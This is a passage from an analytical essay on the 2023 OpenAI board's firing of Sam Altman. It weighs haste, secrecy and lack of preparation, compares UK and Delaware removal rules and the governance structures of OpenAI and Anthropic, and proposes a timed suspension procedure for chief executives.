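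Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and OpenAI never released a full report, so the verdict on Altman's conduct warrants caution. The criticism of the procedure is much more reliable, because Sutskever, who had wanted Altman dismissed, testified that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

The directors were responding to a pattern of behavior rather than a sudden emergency. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and that the pattern involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Taylor said the board's concerns were not about product safety or security, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Toner has since alleged that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety may have played a larger part than Taylor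 suggested. But even on her account, no disaster was imminent that weekend. Each day of waiting was harmful mainly because of what Altman might do if he found out.

### Would a warning have helped?

With more time and a hearing, the board could have tested its evidence. Sutskever claimed in his memo that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, an investment firm Altman used to run, for similar behavior. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. He never asked Lightcap about it, and he didn't speak to Jason Kwon, the executive at the center of an allegation about whether a new model needed a safety review.

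An unchecked claim may still be true. Murati testified in the Musk case that Altman had "undermined" her and didn't always tell the truth, and Sutskever said he had learned no facts since then that changed his view. But he also said he had learned how important firsthand knowledge is in such matters. A board that can't say which of its allegations it has verified will struggle to defend any of them in public.

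The former directors say that warning Altman would have ended the inquiry. Sutskever withheld the memo from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". Toner has given a similar explanation in interviews.

Sutskever's testimony about the previous month supports them. In October 2023 Toner published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic, a competitor. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at least once expressed support for her leaving. So Toner, one of the four directors, was already at risk of losing her seat. Under the bylaws, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have needed only one more vote to remove her without warning.

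Altman also needed to win over only one of the four to block his dismissal, since a 3–3 split is not a majority. Sutskever, one of the four, changed sides three days after the dismissal. If each of them had an independent 10 percent chance of changing sides during a notice period, there would be a 66 percent chance that none did. At 20 percent each, that chance would fall to 41 percent.

Within hours of his dismissal, Altman was planning his return with a communications consultant and the chief executive of Airbnb, and investors were soon pressing for it too. With a month's notice, he could have done the same while still running the company.

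On the other hand, secrecy helped the board only with the first vote. If nearly all the staff would have opposed the dismissal anyway, a warning would have shown the directors this while they could still choose a milder step, such as closer supervision or an outside investigation with Altman still in place. A warning would therefore probably have made a dismissal less likely and a lasting reform somewhat more likely. Whether that is better depends on how dangerous it was to leave Altman in charge, which the directors and the staff disagreed about.

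### Haste, secrecy or lack of preparation

All three factors contributed, and each made the others worse. Secrecy encouraged haste, because every extra day of planning increased the chance that somebody would tell Altman. It also kept the directors from consulting the people whose support they would need. But some of the evidence helps to separate the three factors.

Haste explains only part of what went wrong. The concerns were already a year old, and when a lawyer asked Sutskever why he hadn't verified one of the memo's claims, he said it hadn't occurred to him. A longer wait would not have fixed this unless someone had been assigned to check the claims.

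Secrecy before the vote was defensible for the reasons the directors gave, but by Friday afternoon Altman knew, so there was no longer any surprise to protect. Yet the board's public statement gave no examples when it accused him of not being "consistently candid". The employees complained in their letter that they had asked for specific facts and never received written evidence. The directors may have been protecting their sources or worrying about a lawsuit, but both problems were predictable, and a lawyer could have drafted a fuller statement in advance.

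The evidence is strongest for the directors' lack of preparation. OpenAI had three chief executives between Friday and Tuesday. Murati, the first, was soon trying to rehire Altman, and two other people reportedly turned the job down before Shear accepted it. Microsoft, the largest investor, heard only shortly before the public did. The directors could also have expected staff to object, because the dismissal put at risk an imminent sale of some of the staff's shares, in a deal valuing the company at $86 billion.

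At a meeting after the dismissal, the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. She may have been right in principle, since the nonprofit's purpose was to benefit humanity, not to preserve a business. But it was a disastrous answer to give anxious employees, and a board with a prepared plan for keeping the company running would not have had to give it.

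Better preparation might not have been enough, because Microsoft's offer of jobs made the employees' threat to leave believable, and no statement from the board could have changed that. One case can't show how much pressure a well-prepared board could have withstood.

### Waiting rules in company law

Britain gives company directors a notice period and a hearing. Three sections of the Companies Act 2006 work together:

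- Section 168 lets shareholders remove a director by a simple majority vote at a meeting, whatever the director's contract says.
- Section 312 requires whoever proposes the removal to notify the company at least 28 days before that meeting.
- Section 169 requires the company to send the director a copy at once. The director can have a written reply circulated to shareholders and can speak at the meeting.

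Shareholders can't avoid the meeting by signing a written resolution instead. The removed director can still claim any compensation that the contract provides.

This procedure is reasonably safe because the director usually has no power over the shareholders who vote. The director can lobby them during the 28 days but can't expel them. At OpenAI, Altman was one of the voters, and the same board could vote to remove the others. A notice period suits a decision by an outside body much better than one by the leader's colleagues.

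The British rule also protects only a director's seat on the board. A chief executive is usually an employee as well as a director, and the board can generally end the executive's authority to run the company the same day, though it may have to pay damages.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both registered in Delaware, where the law requires less delay before a leader is removed. A company's bylaws or its board determine how it appoints officers such as the chief executive and how long they serve. Boards normally keep the power to dismiss officers at any time without giving a reason, and the state's corporation law doesn't require a hearing.

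Delaware has a rule that can slow down a divided board. By default, directors can act without a meeting only if all of them consent in writing. A chief executive who sits on the board can therefore force a meeting by refusing to sign. Bylaws usually require notice of a special meeting, often a day or two. But directors aren't entitled to advance notice of particular items on a regular meeting's agenda, as Delaware's Supreme Court explained in *Klaassen v. Allegro Development* (2014). In that case, directors had secretly planned to replace a chief executive and told him at a regular meeting. The court rejected his challenge because he had gone along with the change for months before suing.

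Secrecy is riskier if the leader has the legal power to stop the plan. In *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002), a Delaware court undid a board's actions against a founder who held enough votes to remove directors. His colleagues had hidden their plan so that he couldn't use those votes in time. A board needs to know before it acts whether the leader has that kind of power.

### Suspension during an inquiry

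Employers often respond to serious accusations by suspending the accused employee on full pay while somebody investigates. Acas, the British public body that publishes guidance on workplace disputes, advises employers to keep a suspension brief, review it regularly and make clear that it isn't a punishment.

A board that suspends an executive can remove the executive's authority and computer access before interviewing people who might otherwise have warned the executive. After a suspension, Sutskever could have asked Lightcap and Kwon about the memo's claims on Friday afternoon without endangering the vote.

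A suspended executive is also still an employee. Microsoft could hire Altman on Monday because OpenAI had already dismissed him. If he had only been suspended, he would have had to either wait for the result or resign and give up his claim to the post. That might have weakened the employees' plan to follow him, though some would probably have threatened to leave over a suspension too.

Suspending a leader also makes the public statement easier to write. The board can say that it has received serious allegations, has reached no conclusion and will decide by a certain date. If it dismissed the leader for dishonesty, it would have to defend that finding.

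Suspension doesn't guarantee a fair hearing. Tony Danker, head of the Confederation of British Industry, a business lobby group, stepped aside in March 2023 while a law firm investigated complaints about his conduct. The organization dismissed him on April 11 and named his successor the same day. Danker said he had expected to be invited to put his case before any decision was made. A suspension rule should therefore require a hearing and set a date for it.

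The inquiry also has to be short enough for the company to survive it. WilmerHale's inquiry took about three months from the lawyers' appointment. In that time, an interim leader would have to either overstep by making long-term decisions or hold up the company by postponing them. An inquiry limited to the three or four allegations that could justify dismissal might take a month.

### OpenAI's rules since October 2025

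In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of it. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove every director of the company (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

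The company's directors can therefore vote to remove the chief executive, or the foundation can replace directors who refuse. The foundation's power resembles a second approval, but many people sit on both boards. A director on both who has just voted to keep the chief executive would then have to decide, as a member of the foundation's board, whether to remove directors for voting that way.

Two people are partly outside this overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote. They could investigate a complaint about the chief executive with less to lose than most of their colleagues.

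The safety committee can also stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds, and this power may matter more in an emergency. If the worry is that a chief executive will release a dangerous model, the committee can block the release and leave the question of dismissal for later. Blocking a release wouldn't help against a leader who was misusing a model inside the company.

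One governance expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made a stock market listing difficult.

### Anthropic's rules since it went public

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and has a board of seven. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four directors, and the general shareholder vote elects the other three. A single special share gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of that vote (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The trustees can't suspend or dismiss the chief executive themselves. According to the company's filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

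The trust's four directors can outvote the other three only if all four seats are filled and all four agree. In October one of those seats was empty, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) pointed out that the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force. Read literally, that rule would have let him decide a 3–3 vote on his own dismissal. Anthropic adopted a new charter when it listed, and it should make sure that no such rule applies to votes about the chief executive's own job.

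If the trust's directors refused to dismiss a dangerous leader, the trustees could try to replace them, but one of the four seats has extra protection. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reports that when the trust wants to remove that "designated" director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the question to a vote of employees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee.

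The trust needs all four of its directors to win a 4–3 vote. If the designated director sided with the chief executive, the employees could decide whether the dismissal went ahead. A staff vote is a check on trustees who have panicked or misjudged the company. But 97 percent of OpenAI's employees signed a letter supporting Altman within three days, before anyone had investigated him, so employees might protect a popular leader whether or not the accusations were true.

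The exception for misconduct also gives trustees an incentive to accuse a leader before they have checked the accusation, because alleging misconduct lets them avoid the employee vote.

Others may be able to overrule the trust. Anthropic set it up so that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. loops found no such override in the October charter and presumed that it was in the trust's unpublished agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the later filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Those are the two groups most likely to be loyal to a founder in a dispute over him.

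Anthropic has some notice rules, but they protect the overseers. The trustees must tell the nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee. The original charter entitled the trustees to advance notice of certain major board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Directors planning a dismissal might therefore have to tell the trustees first. The trustees could then provide a useful second review, as long as they kept the plan secret.

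Removing Anthropic's directors may get slower. Once most of the founders have left and their special share has ended, the board will split into three groups with three-year terms. By default, Delaware law lets shareholders remove such a board's directors only for cause. This would protect directors who stand up to investors, but also those who shield a bad chief executive.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
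|---|---|---|
| Who dismisses the chief executive | The company's board | The company's board |
| Who can replace unwilling directors | The foundation, for every seat | The trust, for four of seven seats, with an extra check on one |
| Main conflict of interest | Many directors sit on both boards | The chief executive's sister helps review some of the trust's decisions |
| Published notice period, second vote or interim successor for the chief executive | None | None |

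Either company may have such rules in unpublished bylaws or succession plans. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that companies don't have to disclose very much about how they are governed.

### Dismiss, suspend or replace

| Procedure | Protection in the first hour | Hearing before the final decision | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate dismissal | Good, if the board cuts off access | None | Staff and investors reverse it before the board can explain |
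| Suspension with a dated second vote | Good, if the board cuts off access | Yes | The leader's allies wear down the directors |
| Removal only with a named successor | None until the board finds one | Not necessarily | Directors agree that the leader should go but not on who should follow |

Suspension protects the company as quickly as dismissal does and makes a mistake easier to correct. Immediate dismissal makes sense when little is left to find out, for instance if the executive has admitted the conduct or broken the terms of a suspension. It may also be better for the company when everyone already knows the result.

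Requiring a board to choose a successor before removing a leader, as Germany's parliament must with its chancellor, would not have saved OpenAI's board. The directors had Murati ready to take over on Friday. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but by Sunday she wanted him back. An interim leader needs to agree in advance to stay if colleagues threaten to resign, which is hard for someone who has to work with them afterward. An independent director might be a better interim leader for a month, while the existing executives run their own departments.

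The board also has to decide how many people to tell. If each person who knows has a 5 percent chance of leaking the plan, the risk of a leak is 14 percent with three people and 40 percent with ten. The directors could tell only an outside lawyer, the interim leader and whoever controls the company's passwords. They could write the messages to staff and investors beforehand and send them within minutes of the vote.

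The second vote is the weak point of a suspension because the leader has weeks to persuade directors. Changing who votes would help. In 2023 Sutskever collected evidence against the man he worked for, argued for his dismissal and voted on it. If the rules had made Sutskever a witness and excluded every executive from the vote, the three independent directors would have decided, with two votes needed. If each director had a 10 percent chance of changing sides, as assumed earlier, the decision would have survived 97 percent of the time instead of 66 percent. Directors influence each other, so the real gain would be smaller. The rule should define who is excluded by position or relationship, such as the accused, their relatives and anyone who reports to them, so that a majority can't exclude its opponents by calling them biased.

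A suspension could then run like this:

1. The independent directors and an outside lawyer collect documents quietly and choose an interim leader.
2. They vote to suspend the chief executive on full pay. Security staff cut off the executive's access during the same meeting.
3. Within the hour, the board tells employees and major partners who is in charge, who is investigating and when it will decide.
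4. Within two days, the executive receives the allegations in writing. From then on, nobody may add or remove directors without the consent of the foundation or the trust.
5. The investigator interviews witnesses and reports by day 21, and the executive answers the report in person by day 25.
6. On day 30, the independent directors vote to dismiss or reinstate. They can extend the suspension once, to day 90, if the investigator explains in writing what is still missing.

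If the board hasn't decided by its deadline, the case should pass to the foundation's independent members at OpenAI, or to the trustees at Anthropic. They should have a week to decide, while the interim leader stays in charge. Anthropic would first have to give its trustees that power.
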